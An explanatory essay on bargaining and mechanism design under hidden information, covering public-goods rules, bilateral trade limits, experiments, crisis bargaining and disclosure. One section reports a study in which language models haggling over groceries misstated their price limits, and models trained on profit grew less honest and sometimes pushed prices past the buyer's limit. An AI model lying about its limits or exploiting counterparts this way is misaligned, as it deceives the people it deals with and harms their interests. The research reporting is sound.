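VCG rules also assume that paying for the pump doesn't change how much a farmer wants it. Without payments of this kind there is much less a designer can do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may rank them in any order, truth is a dominant strategy only when one agent dictates the result. (The fixed trade of hay for compost escaped this because it offered only two outcomes.)

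### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, balance the budget by asking for less. In their rule, truth has to be best only on average, given what an agent believes about the others, and only if the others are truthful.

Suppose the well is equally likely to be worth 90 or 40 to Ines and, independently, 70 or 20 to Tom, and both know these odds. If their reported values total at least 100, they dig and each pays 50. Tom also pays Ines his expected gain given her report. If she reports 90, they dig whatever his value is, so he gains 20 or loses 30. That averages −5, so she pays him 5. If she reports 40, they dig only if he values the well at 70, so he gains 20 half the time and pays her 10. By the same rule, Ines pays Tom 15 if he reports 70 and 20 if he reports 20.

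If the well is worth 90 to Ines, she gets 40 − 5 = 35 by telling the truth. If she reports 40, they dig only half the time, and she gets 20 + 10 = 30. Tom's amount is subtracted from both figures, but her report can't affect it. The other three types also do best by telling the truth. Each farmer pays what the other receives, so the budget always balances. In a larger group of *n* agents, each agent pays a share 1/(*n* − 1) of every other agent's amount.

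| | Amount attached to the report | Average gain from taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, value 90 | −5 | 17.5 |
| Ines, value 40 | 10 | −12.5 |
| Tom, value 70 | 15 | 32.5 |
| Tom, value 20 | 20 | 2.5 |

If the well is worth only 40 to Ines, she expects to lose 12.5 by taking part, so she would rather not. Before she knew her value, she expected to gain 2.5 and would have signed up. Hellwig (2021) notes in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* that this kind of rule can attract agents who don't yet know their types but not all of those who do.

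No other efficient, balanced rule could solve this problem for Ines and Tom. If Ines values the well at 40, she gets it half the time, so she will pay at most 20 on average. If she values it at 90, she could pose as the lower type and gain 45 − 20 = 25 on average, so she will pay at most 90 − 25 = 65. Her payments therefore average at most 42.5, and by the same reasoning Tom's average at most 27.5. Together they will pay at most 70 on average, but they dig three times in four, at an average cost of 75. The same conflict rules out fully efficient trade between a buyer and a seller who hide their price limits.

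The rule also depends on the designer knowing what each agent believes. If Ines actually thought there was more than a 62.5% chance that Tom valued the well at 70, she would understate her own value, since they would probably dig anyway. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call their assumption of independent, commonly known beliefs very restrictive and prove that a weaker condition is enough when each agent has finitely many types. Even so, Hellwig finds that no efficient rule that treats more than two agents alike can both balance the budget and keep them truthful whatever the odds are.

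### Why voluntary projects fail in large groups

Suppose a hundred farmers want an irrigation system that costs 50 per farmer. Each farmer independently has an equal chance of valuing it at 90 or 30. The expected value is 60 per farmer, so building it is almost certainly worthwhile.

A farmer who values the project at 30 won't pay more than 30 for it. A farmer who values it at 90 could falsely claim to value it at 30. Her lie would stop the project only if exactly 33 of the other 99 farmers valued it at 90, which happens about three times in 10,000. Since lying puts the project at almost no risk, no rule can get her to pay much more than 30 either. So the farmers can raise only about 30 each, but the project costs 50 each.

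They could make each report matter more by building only if all of them agree to pay 50. But then all of them must value the system at 90, and even with ten farmers, that happens only once in 1,024 times. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that if everyone must agree and types are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that a group agrees to an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is efficient.

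The result applies only if some people might lose from the project. If the project were worth at least 55 to every farmer, they could each pay 50 without reporting anything. Reports are also unnecessary if the total cost stays fixed while the group grows until an equal share is less than the project is worth to any member.

It also matters whether agents' types are independent. When types are correlated, a designer can offer agents bets on what others will report, at odds that attract only honest agents. In theory, even a slight correlation is enough. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, doubt that this would work in a large group, because the designer would have to know what each person believes about particular others. They study procedures that ignore who made which report, among people who know a lot about their neighbours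 but little about anyone further away, and find that voluntary bargaining again fails as the group grows. They concede that some readers may find the restriction to anonymous procedures unjustified.

Their most striking example is American oil. Owners of wells above the same field generally agree that running it as a single unit is more efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unified.

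Whether members can opt out matters a great deal. Hellwig shows that if nobody can, the surplus from Clarke's tax shrinks towards zero in a large group, because hardly anyone's report changes the decision. A large group that can tax its members therefore has little trouble learning what they want. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may be partly why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity. England and France differed in many other ways, so this is at best a partial explanation.

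### When one agent knows what a project is worth to the others

So far, each farmer has known what the water is worth to her. Suppose instead that a well costs 100 and is worth 50 to Tom whatever the flow. It is worth 90 to Ines if the flow is good and 40 if it is poor, and only Tom has surveyed the site. If the flow is poor, they shouldn't dig. But under the shortfall rule, Tom pays only 10 if he says the flow is good, because his report raises the estimate of Ines's value and so lowers his price.

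Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues prove in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) that rules based only on reports can fail in such cases, even under favourable conditions. They propose using reports to make the decision but setting payments later, once there is evidence. If Tom's price depends on the measured flow, a false report of "good" makes him pay 60 for a well worth 50. They apply this approach to online advertising, where clicks show how useful an advertisement was, and to text that a language model writes partly on advertisers' behalf.

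### Whether people tell the truth

In two experiments with Clarke's rule, subjects told the truth less than half the time. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, found far less truthful reporting than they had expected and could not explain why. Mori and Kawagoe (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, offer the explanation that in any given situation some false report does just as well as the truth. Ines pays 40 for the pump whether she reports 41 or 500, so she could play for a long time without learning that her true value, 55, is the only report that is never a mistake. Later work in Japan found that a detailed table of payoffs helped subjects report truthfully a great deal, while practice at calculating payoffs hardly helped.

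Under the shortfall rule, a group can also get stuck in an equilibrium where everyone reports 0, even though truth is a dominant strategy. If all three farmers do this, any one of them would have to pay the full 90 to get the pump, so nobody gains by changing only their own report.

### Agreeing on false reports

VCG rules prevent an agent from gaining by lying alone, but two agents can still gain by colluding. Suppose that under Clarke's rule Tom reports a value of 50 for the pump instead of his true value of 40. He still pays 30, but Ines no longer pays her tax of 10, so she could give him half of what she saves.

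Collusion can also lead the group to fund a project that it shouldn't. If the pump were worth 35 each to Ines and Tom and 10 to Ruth, it would be worth 80 in total, less than its cost. But if Ines and Tom both reported 55, the group would buy it. Neither would pay any tax, because the other's false report would be enough to get the pump bought. They would gain 5 each and Ruth would lose 20. Neither would have a reason to break the agreement, since each would still gain 5 if they reported truthfully while the other reported 55.

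Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012), in *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, tested whether people find such schemes. Subjects knew everyone's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude. Its members showed little sign of colluding when they couldn't communicate, but they did collude when they could.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that losing bidders in a VCG auction can collude to win. Suppose one bidder will pay $2 billion for a pair of radio licences and nothing for just one. Two others will pay $0.5 billion each for a single licence, so they should lose. But if each bids $2 billion, they win both licences for nothing. Each winner pays only the value the other bidders lose because it takes part, and if either winner dropped out, the licences would still be worth $2 billion to the remaining bidders, going by their bids. A single bidder could do the same by registering under two names,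 if the auctioneer can't check identities. These problems disappear if every bidder treats the licences as substitutes, for example if the first bidder would pay $1 billion for either licence alone.

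## Measuring what is lost when two traders hide their price limits

Tom has a spare pump that Ines might buy. His price limit is the least he would accept for it, and hers is the most she would pay. They should trade whenever her limit is higher than his. But each knows only their own limit, and each can hope for a better price by misstating it. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining rules can get two such traders to trade in every case where they should and in no others, if four conditions hold:

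- Each trader's limit could be anywhere in some range, the two ranges overlap, and neither limit gives any clue to the other.
- Both traders care only about their average gain, measured in money.
- Taking part is voluntary.
- Nobody outside the trade puts in money.

The theorem covers haggling and sealed offers as well as honest reports to a broker because, by the revelation principle, a broker can reproduce the equilibrium of any other procedure.

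### What honesty would cost

Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars. If Ines and Tom trade whenever they should, Ines gets the pump with probability *v* when her limit is *v*, because that is the chance that Tom's limit is lower.

If her limit were slightly higher, she could still report *v* and would get the pump just as often and pay just as much. Since the pump would be worth more to her, she would be better off by the increase times *v*. To keep her honest, the rules must give her at least that much extra for reporting her new limit. Her average gain therefore has to grow at the rate *v*. Taking part is voluntary, so her average gain can't be below zero when her limit is 0, and it must therefore be at least *v*²/2 when her limit is *v*. With a limit of 0.7, she must expect to gain at least 0.245. The minimum averages 1/6 over all her possible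 limits.

The same reasoning applies to Tom. If his limit is *c*, he sells with probability 1 − *c* and must gain at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The rules must therefore give the two of them 1/3 on average. But Ines's limit is higher than Tom's only half the time, and then by 1/3 on average, so trading produces an average gain of only 1/6. An outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

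The shortfall is relatively smaller when the ranges overlap less. Suppose Tom's limit is between 0 and 1 and Ines's is between 0.9 and 1.9. They should then trade 99.5% of the time, for an average gain of 0.9, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum subsidy of 0.09 for full efficiency, a tenth of the gain. Without a subsidy, some gains must be lost, but the loss may be small. If Ines and Tom just agreed to trade at 0.95 whenever both were willing, they would get 95% of the possible gains.

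If the ranges don't overlap, nothing need be lost, because both traders will always accept a price between the two ranges.

The impossibility result also depends on its other conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. These traders should deal only when the limits are 1 and 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves that. If every value in between also has some small probability, efficient trade becomes impossible again, though the fixed price would fail only rarely. McAfee (2007) notes in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that efficient trade can also be possible when the two limits are correlated. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a trader's wealth has no effect on how much the object is worth to them. They find that efficient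 trade is possible if the traders' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

### A game of sealed offers

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a simple way for two such traders to bargain. Ines and Tom each write down a price without seeing the other's. If her price is at least as high as his, she buys the pump at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

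When both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, this game has an equilibrium in which

- Tom asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and
- Ines offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

If Ines's limit is 0.7, she offers 0.55. By offering 0.56, she would get the pump 1.5 percentage points more often and gain about 0.15 each time. But she would also pay 0.005 more in the 45% of cases where Tom would have sold to her anyway. The extra gain and the extra cost are both about 0.00225, so she has no reason to change her offer. (When her limit is below 1/4, the formula has her offer more than the pump is worth to her. This does no harm, because Tom never asks for less than 1/4.)

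If Tom's limit is 0.3, he asks for 0.45 and they trade at 0.50. If it is 0.6, he asks for 0.65 and they don't trade, although the pump is worth 0.1 more to her than to him. In general, they trade only if her offer, 2*v*/3 + 1/12, is at least as high as his price, 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so *v* − *c* must be at least 1/4.

Let *d* be the gap between the limits, *v* − *c*. Positive gaps have a probability density of 1 − *d*, so small gaps are more common than large ones. The expected gain from all worthwhile trades is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64, the expected gain from the trades that happen. The traders therefore get 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain. They miss 44% of worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the gain, because the trades they miss are the ones with the least to gain.

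No voluntary, unsubsidised rules can do better in this case. Letting Ines buy when her limit is *v* means leaving more of the gain to every buyer with a higher limit, because each of them could make the same report. These buyers are a share 1 − *v* of possible buyers. Likewise, letting Tom sell when his limit is *c* means leaving more to every seller with a lower limit, a share *c* of possible sellers. A trade with gap *d* therefore produces *d* but requires leaving the traders 1 − *v* + *c*, which is 1 − *d*.

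Without a subsidy, trades must produce on average at least as much as the traders have to be left with, so the average gap among completed trades must be at least 1/2. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. Giving up the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average with the least loss, and giving up those with gaps below 1/4 brings it to exactly 1/2.

A broker who wanted to maximise profit would go further and allow only trades whose gains exceed what the traders must be allowed to keep, meaning those with gaps above 1/2. Trades between Ines and Tom would then produce only half of the possible gains, and the broker would keep half of that.

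The 84% depends on both traders using these particular strategies, and the game has many other equilibria. If Tom always asks for 1 and Ines always offers 0, neither can gain by changing alone, and they never trade. In another equilibrium, both accept only a price of 1/2, so they trade whenever his limit is below 1/2 and hers is above it. They then get 75% of the possible gains, and neither has to work out how much to exaggerate. Fixed prices can do worse when the limits follow other distributions, but McAfee proves that a suitable one loses at most half of the possible gains as long as the seller's median limit is below the buyer's.

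### How well people do

*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight experiments in which people playing the sealed-offer game got a large share of the possible gains. Their offers broadly followed the linear strategies, although the game has many other equilibria. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) describes two more experiments, in which offers over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012) includes a preliminary study with price limits between 0 and 100, in which subjects got 73% of the possible gains, compared with the theoretical maximum of 84%.

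People have done much better when they could talk before making their offers. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that talking took players above the theoretical maximum, especially when it was face to face. The improvement came from pairs who agreed on a single price that reflected both limits, and then both wrote it down. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman) compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication, and also found that communication helps people do better than theory predicts.

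The maximum still applies when the traders can talk first, because a conversation followed by sealed offers is just a longer game. Players who exceed it can't be in an equilibrium where both care only about money, so at least some of them must be passing up a chance to profit by lying. Suppose Ines and Tom agree to state their limits and trade at the midpoint, and Tom is honest. Whatever Ines's limit is, she does best to claim only two-thirds of it, which raises her average gain by a third. If both are honest, together they get all the possible gains, but each gives up the extra profit from lying.

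McGinn and colleagues attribute the honesty to reciprocity, in which one player reveals something and the other responds in kind. *Trust and Truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2009) supports this explanation with an experiment in which pairs of anonymous subjects played a prisoner's dilemma before they bargained. Talking made bargaining much more efficient for pairs who had both cooperated, but had no significant effect if one of them had defected. Subjects who had cooperated lied more about their limits, and bid more aggressively, when their partner had defected, so they seem to have been honest mainly with people they thought deserved it.

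If a few people are always honest, others may have a selfish reason to exaggerate less. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* (Saran, 2009) adds to the model a small share of traders who always reveal their true limits and say that they are keen to trade. Strategic traders use the conversation to announce a tough position, which pushes the honest ones into accepting worse terms. But a strategic trader who then exaggerates too much may miss a good deal with an honest one. Saran proves that with any share of honest traders, however small, there is more efficient trade in equilibrium than the usual maximum allows.

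Talking doesn't always get people close to full efficiency, though. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, tested a case that escapes the theorem because each limit has only two possible values. The seller's limit was 10 or 70 and the buyer's was 30 or 90, all equally likely. A fully efficient equilibrium exists:

1. A seller with a limit of 10 asks for 30, and one with a limit of 70 asks for 70.
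2. A buyer with a limit of 30 offers 30, and one with a limit of 90 offers 70.
3. They trade in every case except when the seller's limit is 70 and the buyer's is 30, which is the only case where they shouldn't.

This equilibrium is fragile because a seller with a limit of 10 gains 30 on average by asking for 30, but would gain just as much by asking for 70 and selling only to buyers willing to pay that much. A buyer with a limit of 30 never gains anything. In the experiment, subjects fell short of full efficiency. Talking face to face helped, but some pairs still failed to trade when both could have gained, because people misstated their limits.

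The timing of communication may also matter. Sopher and Sopher's subjects got 81% of the possible gains when they chatted by computer before learning their limits, and 70% when they chatted afterwards, slightly less than subjects who couldn't chat at all. Those who chatted before learning their limits had no private information to misstate and could only discuss how they would bid. But Sopher and Sopher ran just one session of at most 20 people for each version, so these differences may be due to chance.

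Traders could also opt into an agreement to report their limits and split the gain equally, with the true limits revealed later. When they had this option but couldn't chat, traders got 87% of the possible gains if they chose whether to opt in before learning their limits, and 82% if they chose after. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agreement relies on someone being able to check the reports.

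People also sometimes misstate their limits when they have nothing to gain. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes buyers and sellers who kept misstating theirs even under rules that made honesty a dominant strategy. Rewording the rules may reduce this a little. When Possajennikov and Saran kept the payments the same but asked subjects to state their value or cost instead of a bid or asking price, some were honest more often, but efficiency did not change.

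Outside the laboratory, the losses are harder to measure because researchers cannot see the traders' limits. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen estimated the losses using data on about 265,000 negotiations in the American wholesale used-car trade. Between 17% and 24% of pairs failed to trade even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, losing 12–23% of the possible gains. Hidden limits explain only part of this loss, and the rest arises because the traders achieved less than they could have even with hidden limits.

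Messages also help traders reach deals in a real market. In May 2016, eBay Germany began letting buyers and sellers attach messages to their price offers on its website but not in its mobile app. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) used this difference in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* to estimate the effect. Typically 44% of negotiations ended in a sale, and messages raised the chance of a sale by 8 percentage points for those who used them. The effect grew over the first four weeks, perhaps because people were learning what to write.

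### Language models haggling over groceries

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, May 2026) reports an experiment in which AI language models bargained over goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Two copies of the same model played buyer and seller for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the average of the two prices if the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's. Depending on the version of the game, both sides knew both price limits, only one side did, or each knew only its own limit and the range of the other's. Each model played 80 games of each version.

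The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of games in every version. GPT-5.2 also judged the conversations, including its own, and rated the honesty of traders whose limits were hidden from the other side. On its scale of 0 to 4, 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading claims, 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading, and 4 meant helping the other side even at one's own expense. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average. In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread but told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer's limit was $2.64, and they settled on $2.30.

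When only one side knew both limits, the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the available gain, even though knowing both limits should have been an advantage. The split was close to even when both sides knew both limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side tended to concede towards an ambitious opening price from the uninformed side.

This may be because an uninformed trader can ask for too much without realizing it. Suppose the seller's limit for a bag of rice is $1.80 and the buyer's is $2.40. If both traders know both limits, the seller might open at $2.40 and the buyer at $1.80, and they could settle at the midpoint, $2.10. But a buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 might open at $1.50. If they still settled at the midpoint, they would trade at $1.95, and the buyer would get three-quarters of the gain. An informed seller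 should refuse to settle at the midpoint after such a low offer, but these models apparently often conceded.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the gain. They used two training methods and compared the results with the untrained model.

- When they trained the buyer to face a seller that didn't know its limit, the price fell by about 45% of the gap between the limits. The buyer's honesty score dropped by about 0.35.
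- When they trained the seller to face a buyer that didn't know its limit, the price rose by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the method, and the seller's honesty score dropped by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more extreme method, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost by trading. The share of games that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points.
- When they trained one model to play both roles against itself, it made fewer deals. In the version where only the buyer knew both limits, one method reduced the total gain from 90% to 83% of what was possible.

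The training had not rewarded the models for deceiving anyone. However, lies in the messages may not have caused the higher profits. In one example, the trained model's messages were as bland as before, but its seller opened at a price above the buyer's limit.

The study can't measure the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem predicts, because a deal was always worthwhile. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. The two sides could have traded at $2.10 every time without knowing each other's exact limits, and neither would have lost money. Better bargaining could have saved the deals that the trained models failed to make. A test of the theorem would need overlapping ranges, so that traders couldn't be sure a worthwhile deal existed. If both limits came from the same range, two models that always reached a deal would make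 a mistake half the time.

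## Assessing claims about strength and resources

The price limits that Ines and Tom hid from each other were facts about their goals, which are hard to prove. Capabilities are often easier to prove, but an agent will find it harder to prove that it lacks a capability than that it has one.

If Tom drills to 60 metres, Ines can see that his rig reaches that depth, but if he stops at 40, she can't tell whether it could go deeper. Likewise, he can show her the money in one bank account but can't easily prove that he has no other account. An agent therefore has to produce evidence to seem strong, but may only have to withhold it to seem weak or poor.

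Agents can have reasons to overstate or understate their strength and resources. A state may exaggerate the strength of its army to win concessions, or hide it to catch an enemy unprepared. A farmer who has to share his hay with a neighbour has a reason to understate how much he has.

### Two states that both expect to win

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why states fight when war is costly and they could agree on its likely result without fighting. In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each state more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. Such splits exist because an agreement saves the $40 they would spend on war.

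Now suppose each state is sure it would win. Each then expects war to be worth $80 and demands at least that much, so no deal is possible. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each demands at least $55, which still rules out a deal. At 65%, each would settle for $45, so they could split the money evenly. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 140%.

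The states' true chances of winning add up to 100%, so at least one state must be wrong. Fearon follows Harsanyi in assuming that rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. Two rational states can therefore disagree only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. If they pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and reach a deal. For example, if they agreed that one had a 70% chance of winning, it would accept anything above $50 and the other anything above $10.

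But each state also wants a larger share. Suppose a state has only a 30% chance of winning, and its rival can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The rival would offer just over $10 if it knew the truth, but just over $50 if it thought the chance was 70%. The weak state therefore claims to be strong, as a strong state would, so the rival learns nothing from the claim. In Fearon's model, announcements alone don't change the risk of war, as long as the rival doesn't choose at random between demands.

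In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings did little to change German leaders' minds.

Fearon illustrates a disagreement about strength with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" means 95%, these estimates add up to 145%. With the payoffs in Fearon's bargaining example, Russia would have demanded at least $75 and Japan at least $30, so there would have been no deal.

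Japan's leaders knew more about the two sides' military strength than Russia's did. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reforms and training had improved their own army. They repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions because they thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack.

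Japan might have avoided war with Russia in 1904 by convincing the Russians that the odds were closer to even than they thought. But the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement that the Japanese army was good. Japan might have been more convincing if it had explained how it planned to win, but that would also have made it less likely to win.

This explanation holds only if the Russians misjudged Japan because they lacked information. Fearon quotes a historian who says that many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, perhaps because Japan had deliberately kept it secret. If the contempt came from prejudice instead, better evidence might not have changed their minds.

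### Doubts about strength and doubts about costs

A state's strength affects what its rival can expect from a war, but its willingness to bear the costs doesn't. Fey and Ramsay show in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that this difference affects whether states can be sure of avoiding war.

Suppose both states know that the odds are even, but neither knows how much war would cost the other. They can always avoid war by splitting the $100 evenly, because each expects less than $50 from fighting.

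A state that can dictate terms may still risk war to get more, just as Ines risked losing the well by demanding 70 from Tom. Suppose war would cost the state $20 and its rival either $10 or $45, with equal probability. The state does better on average by demanding $95, which carries an even chance of war, than by demanding $60, which the rival would never refuse. Fearon finds that some risk of this kind is worth taking under very broad conditions, provided the state's own costs of war aren't too high.

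When states are unsure of each other's strength, there may be no procedure that always avoids war. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state beats a weak one 90% of the time, and two states of the same type have even odds. War costs each side $5. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's type has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects $65 from war and must get at least that much from any peaceful arrangement. If the arrangement never leads to war, a weak state can safely claim to be strong, so it must get at least $65 too. Together the two states would need at least $130, which is more than the $100 available.

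A third country or an international organization could keep the peace by adding $30, a kind of subsidy that Fey and Ramsay discuss. Higher war costs would also help. If war cost each side $20, a strong state would expect only $50 from it and would accept an even split. Fey and Ramsay build on Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof about trade, and the reasoning here is similar. But Ines and Tom didn't know whether they should trade at all, whereas these states know that some deal would be better for both than war.

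Agents that know each other's strength perfectly may still fight if that strength is about to change. Suppose two states divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war gets everything from then on. War costs each side $20. One state has an 80% chance of winning this year but will have only a 20% chance next year. If it attacks now, it expects 80% of $200, minus the $20 cost of war, or $140. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole $100 this year and will have no reason to offer it anything next year, so it attacks.

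Both states would do better if the rising state could bind itself to give the declining state $75 each year. The declining state would then get $150 instead of $140, and the rising state would get $50 instead of the $20 it expects from war. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem because the rising state would break such a promise once it was strong enough.

### Why silence should reveal weakness

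Evidence can be more convincing than claims, and an agent that has evidence may lose too much by withholding it. Suppose Tom is one of many owners who rent out drilling rigs. Each owner has an inspector's sealed record of how deep his rig can drill, which he can keep private but not alter. The rigs reach 20, 40, 60 or 80 metres, and each depth is equally common. Ines will pay $1 for each metre she expects a rig to reach.

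1. If no owner showed his record, Ines would pay $50 for any rig. Owners of 60-metre and 80-metre rigs would get more by showing theirs, so they do.
2. Ines now knows that an owner who stays silent has a rig that reaches only 20 or 40 metres, so she offers him $30. An owner whose rig reaches 40 metres would get more by showing his record, so he does too.
3. Only the owners of 20-metre rigs now have nothing to gain by showing their records. Ines therefore offers $20 to anyone who stays silent.

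Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Ines learns the depth of every rig without requiring anyone to show a record. She would have learned nothing from cheap talk, because every owner would have said 80 metres.

The argument holds only if evidence is free to show. Suppose an owner has to pay $15 to have his record unsealed and certified. An owner with an 80-metre rig gets $65 by showing it, and one with a 60-metre rig gets $45. But an owner with a 40-metre rig would be left with $25, less than the $30 Ines pays a silent owner whose rig could be 20 or 40 metres. He therefore stays silent, the unravelling stops, and Ines can't tell 40-metre rigs from 20-metre ones.

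Ines also has to be sure that the evidence exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can fail if a silent agent might have nothing to show. Suppose inspectors have tested a random half of the rigs, and an owner can't prove that his rig is untested. Owners with a record of 60 or 80 metres show it. Those with a record of 20 or 40 metres stay silent, and Ines can't distinguish them from owners without a record.

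Two-thirds of the silent owners are then untested, and their rigs reach 50 metres on average. The other third are hiding their records, and their rigs reach 30 metres on average. Ines therefore pays each silent owner about $43, so an owner with a 40-metre rig does better by hiding his record. The untested owners lose out, because they receive about $43 for rigs worth $50 on average. If only one rig in ten were untested, Ines would pay silent owners about $29, and only the owners of 20-metre rigs would hide their records. Inspecting every rig can therefore be useful even if owners don't have to publish the results.

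Evidence of strength can also expose a weakness. Tom's record might prove that his rig reaches 80 metres but also show that its brakes are failing. A state may create a weakness just by showing its evidence, as Japan would have done by revealing its war plans.

Suppose two states dispute $100, and a war over it would cost each side $20. One state has a secret plan that gives it an 80% chance of winning, but only a 50% chance if its rival has seen the plan. If the state keeps the plan secret and attacks, it expects to gain $60. If it shows the plan, its rival will believe it but needs to offer only just over $30 to avoid war, because the state now expects only $30 from fighting. So the state won't show the plan unless its rival first commits to a settlement that reflects the plan's full strength. A state may refuse arms inspections for a similar reason, if the inspectors would learn where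 its weapons are as well as how many it has. A rival therefore can't conclude that a state is weak because it withholds evidence of its strength.

### Whether people read silence correctly

Even when evidence is free and certain to exist, unravelling requires people to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

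The senders' behaviour depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. They may therefore have stayed silent because they correctly expected it to work, rather than because they didn't understand the game. In the rig example, if Ines took silence to mean an average of 45 metres, an owner with a 40-metre rig would be right to hide his record, and she would overpay for both the 20-metre and the 40-metre rigs. The finding about feedback suggests that someone who deals with many rig owners and later sees how their rigs perform may learn to be more suspicious, but a farmer who digs one well in her life doesn't get that feedback in time to use it.

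### Pretending to be weak

The rig owners all wanted Ines to think their rigs could drill deep. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) studies a strong state that has reasons to look both strong and weak. The state gets a better offer if its rival knows it is strong. But if bargaining fails, it is more likely to win a war if its rival thinks it is weak and hasn't prepared.

In Slantchev's model, the state demands a share and its rival either accepts or fights. Before fighting, the rival can arm itself. Suppose $100 is at stake, war costs each side $10, and arming costs the rival another $10. A strong state wins 90% of the time against an unarmed rival and 50% of the time against an armed one. A weak state wins 10% of the time whether or not the rival arms, so the rival wants to arm only if it thinks the state is likely enough to be strong.

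With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which a weak state always demands $40, while a strong state sometimes demands $70 and sometimes $40.

- Only a strong state demands $70, so the rival knows what it is facing. It accepts a third of the time, and otherwise arms and fights. War against an armed rival is worth $40 to the strong state, so the demand is worth $50 on average.
- If the state demands $40, the rival accepts three-quarters of the time and otherwise fights without arming. War against an unarmed rival is worth $80 to a strong state, so this demand is also worth $50 to it on average.

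If the rival initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state pretends to be weak a third of the time. A demand of $40 then comes from a strong state one time in four. At that probability, the rival expects $60 whether it accepts, fights unarmed or arms and fights.

In Slantchev's model, a strong state feigns weakness less often when surprise gives it a larger advantage, because its rival then has more to gain from arming and will arm on weaker suspicion. For example, if the strong state had a 40% chance against an armed rival instead of 50%, it could feign weakness only a quarter of the time without prompting the rival to arm.

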